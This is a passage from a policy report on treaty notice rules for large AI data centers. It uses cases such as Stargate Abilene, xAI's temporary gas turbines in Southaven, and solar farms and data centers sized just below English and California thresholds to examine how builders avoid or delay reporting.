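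Epoch AI found one group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi only after reading that the company had data centers in Madison County. Even once found, standard Amazon buildings are hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. A notice stating the planned power would help most with buildings like these.

### Forecasts for 1 GW and what happened

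In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the sites it studied take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of facility power from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, not a completed result. Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026, according to Cleanview |
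| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2026 | Above 1 GW by late November 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | About 760–950 MW in late November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 810–1,010 MW in late November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

The ranges for Microsoft and Meta are Epoch AI's late-November figures for IT power, increased by 20 to 50 percent to estimate facility power. By then Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site, with 1,246 MW of IT power.

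At least three of the five sites were late, and Prometheus probably was too. Part of Prometheus's shortfall comes from a correction in April 2026, when Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. Delays like these do little harm to a notification rule, because other states get more time than they were told to expect.

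Abilene took about 29 months from land clearing to 1 GW, well within the range that Epoch AI reported. But the first building opened after only 16 months with 147 MW of facility power, already above a 100 MW threshold. The time to 1 GW therefore overstates how much warning other states would have before a site crosses such a threshold.

A higher threshold would probably not lengthen the notice. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) studied 138 American projects scheduled to open in 2025 and found that the largest often took no longer to build than smaller ones. It also found that typical construction times had fallen by five months. SynMax sells satellite monitoring to companies that plan around such dates, so it has an interest in showing that older estimates are wrong, but the Abilene buildings fit its finding.

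The fastest project in SynMax's sample was a Meta site that put chips in large tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished. Land clearing began on April 27, 2025, and the first structures were up eight weeks later. If the site opened before the end of 2025, as scheduled, the work took at most eight months.

### Projects that changed or stopped

OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW. A notice for the expansion would have described the construction correctly but named the wrong user. Other states might care a great deal about which company controls 900 MW of computing, so a change of tenant should require an update even when the building plan stays the same.

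By contrast, construction itself paused in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Ten months later, Epoch AI still forecast that the whole site would be running by September 2027. A register that deleted projects as soon as work stopped would have lost track of one that its owner might well finish. Marking the project as paused and asking for regular confirmations, like those in the 2024 US proposal, would avoid that.

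Crusoe's project near Cheyenne, Wyoming, may be closer to an actual false alarm. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД, хотя один из* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says Crusoe stopped construction of the 1.8 GW campus at a customer's request. Collins' *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center* (2026) reports that the company had failed to win customers including Google. In either case, Crusoe had started work on a very large site without a secure tenant.

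These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and neither can Epoch AI's database, because it leaves out projects that look unlikely to be finished. The available figures are for earlier stages. SynMax found that companies had announced nearly 600 American projects for 2026, totaling more than 30 GW, but it expected only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open that year. Some of the rest will open later. According to Converge Digest, Crusoe had a pipeline of over 40 GW in June 2026, with contracts for 4.9 GW of it.

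Requiring notice only once land clearing begins would filter out most of these plans. This trigger would also be harder to abuse than an announcement, because a company that delayed clearing to postpone its notice would also delay its data center.

### Horinger and China's energy review

Huawei took 20 months at Horinger, four more than the first Abilene building took. An official ceremony publicly marked the start of work, but outsiders still had trouble following the project. Epoch AI used the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, and water vapor above the cooling towers, to infer that buildings were operating.

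The campus's planned size is even less certain. Epoch AI projects 351 MW of IT power by early 2028, but one report suggests Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. In August 2026, construction had not begun on one building in the known plan.

The Chinese government can learn a project's planned energy use before construction. Under 2023 rules from the National Development and Reform Commission, a company had to pass an energy review before starting to build. The rules exempted a project only if it would use less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent and less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Provincial authorities reviewed projects that would use 10,000 tonnes or more.

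Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, 5 million kilowatt-hours is about 0.6 MW, and 10,000 tonnes is about 9 MW if all the energy is electricity, converted by its direct energy content. A data center with 100 MW of facility power that ran at 70 percent of capacity would use 613 million kilowatt-hours a year, over a hundred times the lower limit, so any site that a 100 MW treaty threshold covered would need a review.

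China could use the energy review as its notification trigger without creating a new procedure for builders. The review measures energy rather than computing, so it suits a power threshold but would not identify the chips. Other states would have trouble confirming the date of the decision unless China published or shared it. At Horinger, the first dated events in Epoch AI's timeline are the ceremony and the land clearing. A later local government announcement helped date the completion of another building, but it came only about three months before that building's expected start.

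### The longest notice for a fast and a slow project

Nobody can give notice of a project before planning it, so the longest feasible notice is the time from the first real commitment to the first operation:

longest notice = time from commitment to land clearing + time from land clearing to first operation

For a fast project like Meta's tents, the second part lasts at most about eight months. The length of the first part is unknown, but Crusoe registered two of its later Abilene buildings five to eight weeks before their stated start. If the first part lasts two months, a fast project could give about ten months' notice.

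Abilene began operating 45 months after the land deal, which makes it a slow project by that measure. But land clearing started 29 months after the deal, and for most of the time before that, the stated purpose was Bitcoin mining. An accurate notice in 2021 would have described a large electrical load without mentioning AI. Other states could count on only the last 16 months, plus any time before land clearing when Crusoe had already committed to an AI site.

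A treaty meant to provide a year's notice would therefore fail for the fastest builders unless it also made them wait, for example by forbidding a site to operate until 12 months after its notice. Such a rule would not have delayed Abilene, where notice at land clearing would have come 16 months ahead. Meta would have had to leave its chips idle for months or commit much earlier. AI companies compete to open sites first, so they would strongly resist the rule, and states that wanted only information would have little reason to insist on it.

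### Business secrets and local opposition

Companies can reasonably object that early notice reveals their plans. A rival that learns of a project may bid for the same land, power or turbines, and a landowner may raise the price. Crusoe's filings show how much builders value secrecy. Crusoe called Buildings 1 and 2 "Project Ludicrous" and later ones "Project Plaid", and the registered owner of Building 6 was Data Center 3-8 Hold Co. In March 2025, two months after OpenAI announced Stargate, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) noted that not all the companies involved had formally announced the tenants yet.

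Notice can also give opponents time to organize. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown, Ohio, the location of another Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and that a site in Michigan faces local opposition. Residents may have good reasons to object, and a company's wish to avoid their objections is a weak argument for keeping a site secret. But an international agreement does not have to specify when residents learn of a project, because each country can leave that to its own planning law.

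Keeping the first of the staged notices confidential would answer much of the objection. The host state could send it to other governments when the builder committed to the project, and the treaty secretariat could publish it once earthworks began. If Crusoe had given notice on the day land clearing started, the project would have stayed secret for only seven more weeks, until the company announced it. The earthworks were visible by satellite throughout that time.

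Confidentiality would be less reassuring to a company worried about a foreign government. An American builder might fear that Chinese officials would pass its plans to Chinese companies, and the agreement would require sending the notice to those officials. The best protection is to ask for little at first. A data center's location and power in megawatts reveal far less about a company's strategy than its customers, chip orders or model plans. Once construction is under way, the location and power are soon fairly easy to estimate anyway. The tenant and chip type could wait for the later stages.

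Secrecy also weakens the agreement. Independent analysts cannot compare a confidential notice with permits and images, so only governments could catch an error in it. Publishing the notice when earthworks begin would limit the secrecy to the months when there is nothing on the ground to check.

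## xAI's gas-powered sites in Memphis and Southaven

A grid-connection request gives early warning only if the builder needs the grid before the site can open. Elon Musk's xAI began running two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, on gas turbines instead. The turbines for the second one, Colossus 2, are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Eighteen of them, with a combined output of about 364 MW, arrived in August 2025. Mississippi's environmental regulator first heard of them a week before the first delivery, and it required no air permit because it considered them temporary.

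Much of the evidence with specific dates comes from the NAACP, a civil rights organization that is suing xAI over air pollution. It obtained emails between xAI and the regulator through public records requests. The NAACP has an interest in making xAI look secretive, but an inventory that xAI's subsidiary later gave the regulator largely confirms the NAACP's account of the first 27 turbines.

### Colossus 1

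xAI announced Colossus 1 in June 2024. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), members of the public discovered within a few months that 35 turbines without permits were powering it. In January 2025 a company affiliated with xAI, CTC Property, applied for an operating permit for 15 turbines. By the end of that summer, the site was drawing power from both permitted turbines and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

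The application would have been a fairly good guide to the size of the site. Turbines of the same model that xAI later brought to Southaven produce about 13 MW each, so the 15 in the application would supply about 195 MW, close to the 205 MW calculated earlier for 100,000 H100s. But CTC Property filed the application seven months after the announcement, when turbines were already running, and it covered fewer than half as many turbines as the public had found.

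Opponents also appealed the Memphis permit. An anonymous online timeline, *Primary documents*, reports that the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025 by six votes to one.

### How the Southaven plant grew

xAI bought the Memphis property for Colossus 2 in March 2025. In May the city's utility disclosed that it had discussed supplying up to 1.1 GW from the grid, but that xAI had made no final request. In July xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the Southaven land and applied for a permit to build a permanent gas plant there.

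On July 25, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality by email that it would use "portable gas-fired combustion turbines" until it had the permit. xAI did not mention their number, model or capacity. Four days later, the department replied that the turbines would need no permit if they stayed on their trailers and each left within 12 months.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's July 30, 2026, *Agreed Order* with MZX Tech lists every temporary turbine with its arrival date and expected output. The totals below come from adding up that list.

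| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | 39 MW |
| August 20, 2025 | 7 | 108 MW |
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 364 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 505 MW |
| April 30, 2026 | 43 | 970 MW |
| May 31, 2026 | 58 | 1,387 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW |

The turbines' total capacity passed 100 MW on August 20, which was 26 days after the email. With GB300 chips and a peak PUE of 1.4, the August total of 364 MW could supply up to 269,000 H100-equivalents. The number in use was probably lower, since xAI may have kept some turbines as spares.

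The department also received some of its information late. On September 10, xAI's consultant said an eighteenth turbine had yet to arrive, although the inventory lists all 18 as arriving in August. On December 11, the consultant announced that nine more would arrive by December 18, but six of them had already arrived by December 7.

Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI kept adding turbines without telling the state in advance. In May 2026, when there were 46 turbines, the department told the news site Mississippi Today that xAI had no duty to notify it. When asked whether there was any limit on the number of turbines, the department said it was "evaluating the situation".

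### How the exemption removed the air permit as a signal

A large gas plant in the United States normally needs an air permit before construction, and the state publishes a draft for comment. Epoch AI finds that permit applications often include the owner, the address, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A data center that runs on grid power usually needs a permit too, for its diesel backup generators. The capacity of these generators is a less reliable guide to peak demand at the largest AI sites, where it is increasingly well below that demand.

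The permanent Southaven plant went through this process. The department published the draft permit on January 16, 2026 and held a public hearing on February 17. The state's permit board unanimously approved the permit for the 41 turbines in March, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. The process took about seven months, while the first temporary turbines arrived seven days after xAI's email.

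The permit process revealed the subsidiary's air pollution modeling before January. 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* quotes a Memphis newspaper that obtained the modeling through a public records request soon after the department approved the temporary turbines. That record existed only because xAI also wanted a permanent plant. A company that planned to run temporary turbines until its grid connection was ready could have built the same site without applying for a permit for its main power supply.

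The 12-month limit applies to each turbine separately. The first turbines arrived in August 2025 and the last must stop by July 14, 2027, so temporary turbines could operate in Southaven for almost two years. The state also let 13 turbines run until the end of 2026, up to five months past their original deadline, because the permanent ones were late. A builder could therefore rely on exempt turbines for longer than the 16 months it took to build and open the first building at Abilene.

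### What the regulator, the company and the court concluded

The department has accepted xAI's interpretation of the rules from the start. The July 2026 order states that running the turbines without permits did not violate Mississippi's permitting requirements. In return, MZX Tech agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines after July 15, remove the existing ones by fixed dates and report removals every two weeks. Environmental groups replied that the order would allow another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

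xAI's legal defense is that the turbines are mobile and temporary, and that it relied on the department's letter. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) replies that federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it stays in place while running, even when it is mounted on a vehicle. Mississippi's list of exemptions includes "mobile sources" but has no category for temporary equipment. The NAACP also points to concrete pads, transformers and exhaust stacks about three stories high as signs of a long-term plant. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

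The federal government sided with xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, with a supporting declaration from the Pentagon. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency backed the request in July. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

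On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reports that the judge did not consider the turbines "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan. The department had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that view did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

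The ruling came 15 months after the first turbines arrived, when all 69 had already been delivered. The fines are also small compared with the value of opening early. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a year of fines for one violation would be 0.15 percent of the cost of a 1 GW site. Several violations would multiply the fines, but a company racing to open might still accept them.

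An AI agreement that relied on air permits would have the same problem. A state agency could interpret an exemption broadly, and a national government that considered the data center important for defense might be reluctant to correct it. Other countries would then have no air permit to ask about, even if a court later found that the builder had needed one.

### What each record showed, and when

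The table measures each record against August 20, 2025, when the turbines on site could first supply 100 MW.

| Record | Date | Time from August 20, 2025 | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the Memphis property | March 2025 | About 5 months before | The location, but not the power supply |
| Utility's statement about the grid | May 5, 2025 | 3.5 months before | Talks about up to 1.1 GW, with no final request |
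| Application for the permanent plant's air permit | July 2025 | 3 to 7 weeks before | Plans for a large gas plant, at first known only to the regulator |
| Email about temporary turbines | July 25, 2025 | 26 days before | That turbines were coming, but not how many |
| Turbine contract | Before August 1, 2025 | At least 19 days before | The number and models, known to the supplier |
| Gas connection | Before the first turbine ran | Unknown | The amount of fuel the site could take, known to the gas supplier |
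| Aerial and thermal photographs | October 31, 2025 | 10 weeks after | 18 turbines, at least nine of them running |
| Draft permit for the permanent plant | January 16, 2026 | 5 months after | The permanent plant, but not the temporary turbines |

The dates of the photographs show only when the NAACP's side looked, and the turbines may have been visible earlier. A government with its own satellites might have noticed them in August. Generating power on site removes a utility's record, but running turbines give off heat that a thermal camera can detect.

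Counting turbines in aerial or satellite images is less reliable. In its complaint, the NAACP counts 27 turbines at the plant in a satellite image from April 7, 2026. The inventory lists 37 on that date, a difference of 300 MW. The ten newer turbines may have been outside the area the NAACP examined, but an error that large equals the capacity of three sites at a 100 MW threshold.

A turbine contract would have revealed the most, because it specifies the number of turbines and their capacity before any arrive. For permanent turbines, the contract could come long before operation, since supply delays are why xAI's are late. Temporary turbines are harder to trace through the manufacturer. Twelve of the 69 belong to two older generations that the NAACP believes the manufacturer no longer sells. If xAI rented them or bought them used, the manufacturer's records would list an earlier owner, so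 a rule would also have to cover rental companies and resellers.

The gas connection is useful because fuel use limits how much electricity a plant can generate. At an efficiency of 35 to 40 percent, generating 364 MW of electricity requires 910 to 1,040 MW of heat from gas, about three times the Espoo Convention's threshold for combustion plants. But the gas supplier might not know that the customer was a data center. In Southaven, a big gas connection could have looked unremarkable because, according to Oladimeji (2026), the site used to have a Duke Energy power plant. The site may already have had a gas pipeline, although the NAACP lists new supply lines as part of the construction.

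A search for xAI's name could also have missed the applications, because CTC Property filed the one in Memphis and MZX Tech filed the one in Southaven. The data center and its power plant were in different states, so neither state's environmental regulator would necessarily have had full information about the project.

### Data centers that avoid or delay the grid

xAI's reliance on temporary turbines is unusual, but other builders also generate power on site. Stargate Abilene, for example, has a permit for its own gas plant as well as its grid approval. SpaceX intends to go further. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, promised President Trump that the company would develop 1.2 GW as the main source of power for Colossus 2 and do so "for every additional data center as well", according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

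Federal regulators are making it easier to build data centers beside power plants. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered changes at PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes new grid services for data centers that agree to limit how much power they take. A data center that accepts interruptible service could reserve any amount, including 0 MW. A power plant's owner could also disconnect the plant from PJM's grid and supply only the data center.

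PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. On the same day, FERC opened proceedings for all six regional grid operators under its authority, partly about how they treat data centers that share a site with a power plant.

These options would let a 1 GW data center avoid a notification threshold based on reserved grid capacity, because it could reserve none. FERC's 50 MW definition of a large load also leaves out loads co-located with power plants. PJM has a separate 50 MW limit on how much demand a customer may subtract from its grid charges by generating power on site. That limit reduces the savings from generating more than 50 MW on site, but it does not forbid such generation or require anyone to report a planned data center.

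Most such sites may still appear in grid records. Epoch AI says companies use on-site power mainly to open sooner, and it expects their data centers will "almost always" connect to the grid eventually. Colossus 1, for example, was getting grid power by the end of summer 2025.

But that was more than a year after xAI announced the site, and the computers had been running on turbines for much of that time. The request for a connection must have come before the power did, but a company with its own turbines has less reason to hurry. A grid-based rule would therefore probably catch most of these sites eventually, which would help prevent permanent secrecy, but some notices would arrive after the site opened. A later connection could also be much smaller than the data center's full demand.

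### A threshold on power from any source

A treaty could apply its threshold to the total power a data center is planned to use, whether or not that power comes from the grid. A site with 60 MW from the grid and 60 MW from its own turbines would then exceed a 100 MW threshold. The threshold would also cover a site of that size powered entirely by gas, solar panels, fuel cells or a reactor, even though some of these sources need no air permit.

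The rule would have to measure how much power the data center can draw, not the combined capacity of all its possible power sources. At Colossus 2, adding the 1.1 GW of grid power discussed with the utility, the 1.2 GW permanent plant and the 1.7 GW of temporary turbines gives 4 GW. Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power in late November 2026 implies about 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power. The sum is too high because the permanent turbines are meant to replace the temporary ones, and the grid talks may not have led to a full-sized connection. xAI also plans to use the Southaven plant for a third data center, Colossus 3.

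The notice could therefore give the data center's maximum planned demand and list its sources with the capacity and start date of each. Inspectors could then check that:

grid capacity + on-site generation + other direct supply ≥ declared facility power

A shortfall would suggest that the builder had left out a power source or planned to open in stages. A large surplus might only mean spare turbines, but inspectors could ask about it. Sources in another country would also have to count, since a power plant just across the border could supply a data center as Southaven supplies Memphis.

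This threshold would have covered Colossus 2 from the beginning. By May 2025 xAI was discussing 1.1 GW with the Memphis utility, so its plans were far above 100 MW even without a final grid request. The lead time would have depended on what triggered the notice. Notice at the permit application in July 2025 would have come about six months before Musk announced on January 17, 2026 that Colossus 2 was operating, but only about three months before the thermal photographs showed turbines running.

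A binding contract for turbines, construction or chips might have come earlier. But an on-site power plant removes the long wait for a grid connection, so the time between commitment and operation may be short even if the builder reports honestly.

The host state would need records to catch a builder that did not report. It could require gas suppliers, turbine sellers and rental companies to report any agreement to serve more than, say, 50 MW of generation at one site. Most of these agreements would be for ordinary power plants and factories, so the government would have to ask what the power was for before passing anything on. It would also have to require notice even when the generators are exempt from an air permit, and count temporary generators from the day the builder contracts for them.

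The inventory in the Southaven order shows that such a duty is practical. Its three pages list the model, capacity, arrival date and removal date of all 69 turbines. If MZX Tech had filed the first 18 lines before August 2025, the department would have known that a 364 MW plant was coming.

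## Staying below a threshold by dividing or sizing projects

Even when a threshold counts power from every source, a builder can keep a large project below it in three ways. Sizing means planning a single site just below the threshold, such as 99 MW for a 100 MW threshold. Splitting means dividing one project among several sites or legal owners. Phasing means building in stages that are each below the threshold.

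Sizing projects to stay below a limit can produce bunching, an unusual number of projects just below that limit. English solar farms and California data centers both show signs of it. Neither limit concerned AI, and crossing either one burdened builders far more than sending a notice would.

### English solar farms at 49.9 MW

Until the end of 2025, a solar farm in England of more than 50 MW needed approval from a government minister instead of the local council. *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024), by the trade body Solar Energy UK, counted 174 farms built or planned at 49.9 MW and none proposed between 50 and 99.9 MW. According to IPE Real Assets, an investment magazine, 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024. If the two counts cover the same projects, developers sized about 9 percent of them at 49.9 MW.

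The trade body favored a higher limit, but the government described the same pattern. In May 2025 the energy minister Lord Hunt told Parliament that many projects were "artificially capping their capacity", according to Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025). He explained that better panels produce more power from the same land, so the old limit had come to cover mid-sized farms. Better chips have the opposite effect on a megawatt threshold for data centers, because developers give up less each year by staying below it.

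Solar developers had strong reasons to stay below 50 MW. *6 months on* (2026), by the British consultancies Frankham and Alpaca Communications, puts local approval at 12 to 18 months if the council agrees the first time, and the national process at three to four and a half years. For a farm of about 51 MW, the national process typically cost between £750,000 and £2 million. A council would charge about £183,000, although the developer would also have to pay for the studies behind the application.

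The limit rose to 100 MW on December 31, 2025. Frankham X Alpaca Communications list seven early projects that could use the local process as a result. Five are between 98 and 100 MW, and the other two are 55 and 60 MW. The consultancies chose these examples, so the sample is not representative, but it suggests that the bunching moved with the limit.

A developer can also have an innocent reason for choosing a size just below a limit. A solar farm's size often depends mainly on the capacity that the grid operator offers, and a developer offered 49.9 MW has little reason to build more. But grid offers alone are unlikely to explain why nobody proposed a farm between 50 and 99.9 MW. According to the consultancies, a developer offered 75 MW would reduce the project to 50 MW and leave the rest of the connection unused.

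In a 2022 case that may have involved splitting, Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two 49.9 MW solar farms on adjacent land. The applicants were different companies with the same address, agent and landowner. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate, which handles applications under the national process, whether to treat the farms as one.

The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) discusses whether several solar farms would count as one project. The relevant factors include whether the farms would share a grid connection, an operator and a construction contractor, and whether they would look like a single solar park. The Inspectorate also considered relevant the developer's argument that the farms would operate independently. It could not give a binding answer, and it knew of no court ruling on the question, 14 years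 after Parliament had passed the law.

Whether a project falls below the limit can also depend on how the rule measures capacity. Someone else asked the Planning Inspectorate about a solar farm with 205,656 panels and a claimed capacity of 49 MW, or only 238 watts per panel. At 300 watts each, a common rating for panels of that size, they could produce about 62 MW. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, government policy now counts the capacity of the inverters, the devices that convert the panels' output for the grid. A farm can therefore be lawfully below the limit even if the combined rating of its panels is well above it.

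### California data centers just below 100 MW

California does not license data centers, but the California Energy Commission reviews any thermal power plant of at least 50 MW, including a group of backup diesel generators at a data center. It can exempt plants of up to 100 MW from full licensing and leave the permits to local authorities. Larger plants need a state license.

The table shows six data centers whose builders applied for this exemption. The combined rating is the number of generators multiplied by the maximum output of each.

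| Data center | Generators | Combined rating | Capacity in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurelwood | 56 of 3 MW | 168 MW | 99 MW |
| McLaren | 47 of 2.75 MW | 129 MW | 98.67 MW |
| Gilroy, first plan | 50 of 2.5 MW | 125 MW | 96 MW |
| Inyokern | 40 of 3 MW | 120 MW | 99 MW |
| Great Oaks South | 36 of 3.25 MW and 3 of 0.5 MW | 118.5 MW | 99 MW |
| Pittsburg | 37 of 3 MW | 111 MW | 92 MW |

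The generators at all six have combined ratings above 100 MW, mainly because data centers install spares. At Laurelwood, the commission lists 99 MW, the most electricity the whole data center can draw. At Great Oaks South, the builder told the commission that the generators together could not produce more than 99 MW. These 99 MW figures are therefore close to what a treaty would call facility power, and the McLaren and Inyokern figures probably are too.

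The commission lists up to 99.8 MW for the Lafayette data center, while CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews, gives a maximum of 72 MW for Bowers. The Pittsburg figure also comes from CEQAnet. Five of the eight applications are between 98 and 100 MW, but the eight are not a complete list.

A broader count also suggests that developers size projects to stay below the threshold. *Certification of thermal powerplants* (2024), from the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, found that data centers had received 12 of the 31 exemptions granted since the 1980s. Ten of the 12 came in the previous five years and added more than 857 MW, an average of about 86 MW each. Sizes spread evenly between 50 and 100 MW would have averaged 75 MW.

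No data center operating in California used more than 100 MW in 2025, according to Capital & Main's *As California AI Data Centers Grow, So Does Dirty Energy*. This is weaker evidence, because until recently few data centers anywhere were that large. The same article reports that a technology industry group sponsored a bill to raise the limit for exemptions, to 200 MW in its first version and 150 MW in a later one, but the bill never reached a final vote. The group would have had little reason to sponsor the bill if the limit had not constrained builders.

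### Gilroy's two phases of 49 MW

Amazon first proposed its project in Gilroy, south of San Jose, in one large application, then divided it into two smaller phases. The California Energy Commission's *Order Establishing Committee* (2021) describes the December 2020 plan, in which 50 diesel generators would supply up to 96 MW to two buildings. Amazon Data Services' *Description of Gilroy Data Center* (2022), sent to the city, includes diesel backup only for the first building, enough for a maximum demand of 49 MW. Amazon planned to add the second building four to seven years later and hoped to back it up with batteries or fuel cells.

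CEQAnet's *Gilroy Data Center* gives a maximum demand of 49 MW for each building, so the campus could still draw 98 MW. But the diesel plant was now 1 MW below the size at which the state commission must review it. The commission lists the original application among projects that ended without a license or whose license expired. A city official approved the project in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Data Center Approved Without Public Vote in California* (2026).

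Amazon said it split the project into phases to match construction to customers' demand, and because it expected cleaner backup equipment to become reliable enough by the time it built the second phase. Both reasons are plausible, and the change also reduced the number of diesel generators. The public record doesn't establish that Amazon chose 49 MW to avoid the state's review. A notification rule should therefore not depend on proving a builder's motive. It could instead count the planned 98 MW.

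There is no comparable evidence from Texas yet. Its 75 MW rule for grid connections applies to a single site, and the state's regulator can adjust the number, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). No public count of loads just below 75 MW appears to exist. ERCOT's grouped study excludes them, so its records would not show whether projects cluster just under the threshold. The evidence from England and California is better because projects below their upper limits still need an approval that leaves a record.

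### One computing system in several places

Companies divided their computing among buildings long before anyone proposed a threshold for AI. As its number of users grew, Meta moved from single data centers to regions with several buildings each (Meta, 2025). Individual AI clusters now use the same arrangement. *Building Prometheus* (Meta, 2026) describes the company's Prometheus cluster, which will span several buildings in one region and connect tens of thousands of chips. The network can also join data centers in different regions.

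Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) put Meta's cluster around New Albany, Ohio, at 471 MW of IT power in early October 2026. The chips were in weatherproof tents, rented facilities and ordinary data center buildings. A threshold of 100 MW per building could miss parts of the cluster. A rule based on who owns the building could also miss the rented space, even though Meta owns and uses the chips.

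In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated fiber network connected its Fairwater site in Wisconsin with another in Fayetteville, Georgia, so both could work on the same training run. The two are about 1,100 kilometers apart, and a signal needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip. Each site is large enough to exceed a 100 MW threshold, but the same kind of network could connect smaller sites that each fall below it.

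The amount of data that sites must exchange is a bigger obstacle than this delay. In the earlier example, sending a trillion-weight model's corrections over a 100 Gbit/s link took 160 seconds. If a training step lasted five seconds and the sites exchanged corrections after every step, the chips would spend about 97 percent of their time waiting. The builder could buy far more network capacity, or let each site work alone for 100 steps (500 seconds) and send the corrections in the background.

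Studies published in 2025 and 2026 generally found that having sites exchange data less often during training can reduce the traffic between them by a factor of a hundred or more with little loss of quality, though mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that companies could spread even a 10 GW training run over about two dozen sites without a large increase in cost or time. Projects that trained models over ordinary internet connections remained far smaller than the largest commercial runs.

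The cost of splitting a project depends on whether the builder would have used several sites anyway. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 300 MW data center costs about $9 billion. If dividing it raised the cost by 30 percent, the increase Scher and Thiergart thought a government could afford, the builder would pay another $2.7 billion. An ordinary company would not spend that much to avoid sending a short notice, though a government trying to hide a project might. A company that already planned several sites, perhaps because no single location had enough power, could stay below the threshold at no extra cost.

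### A 300 MW project at four sites

Suppose a treaty sets a notice threshold of 100 MW of facility power, and a builder splits a 300 MW project into four sites of 75 MW. With GB300 chips and a peak PUE of 1.4, each site has about 55,400 H100-equivalents and the whole project has about 222,000. Whether the builder owes notice depends on the aggregation rule, which determines when several buildings, sites or phases count as one project.

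| Arrangement of the four sites | Rule per site | Rule per owner | Rule on linked capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns them and links them | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Four subsidiaries of one parent each own a site, and the parent links them | No notice | Notice only if the rule counts subsidiaries together | Notice |
| Four unrelated companies own them and rent them to one AI company, which links them | No notice | No notice, unless the rule also counts tenants | Notice |
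| One company owns them and runs separate services at each | No notice | Notice | No notice |

The per-site rule misses all four arrangements. The rule on linked capacity matches the states' concern most closely, since it covers every arrangement in which the chips can work together. But the builder may install the links last, or could add them years later, and outsiders would have trouble seeing them. A definition based on connection speed would also become less reliable as training methods needed less traffic between sites. Scher and colleagues' definition of a networked cluster avoids this weakness by also counting chips that work on tasks together, but that test is hard to apply before the chips are running.

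The per-owner rule can apply earlier than the rule on linked capacity, because ownership is usually settled before construction. Suppose the builder commits to a new site every six months and each takes 20 months to build. Committed capacity reaches 150 MW with the second site, in month 6. Notice at that point would come 14 months before the first site opened in month 20. If the builder ordered the links only in month 24, notice under the rule on linked capacity would come four months after that opening. If the per-owner rule covered all the capacity the builder had planned, notice would be due at the start.

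Counting by owner would also produce many notices about unrelated sites. A large cloud company has far more than 100 MW in total, so without a further limit it would have to give notice of every new server room. The treaty could exempt sites below 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. To avoid giving notice of a 300 MW project, a builder would then have to split it among more than thirty sites, each with its own power supply, staff and network connection. The rule should also treat a company that rents most of a site's chips as though it owned them. Otherwise a company could avoid notice by renting from four landlords who are each below the threshold.

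### How courts and regulators combine separate projects

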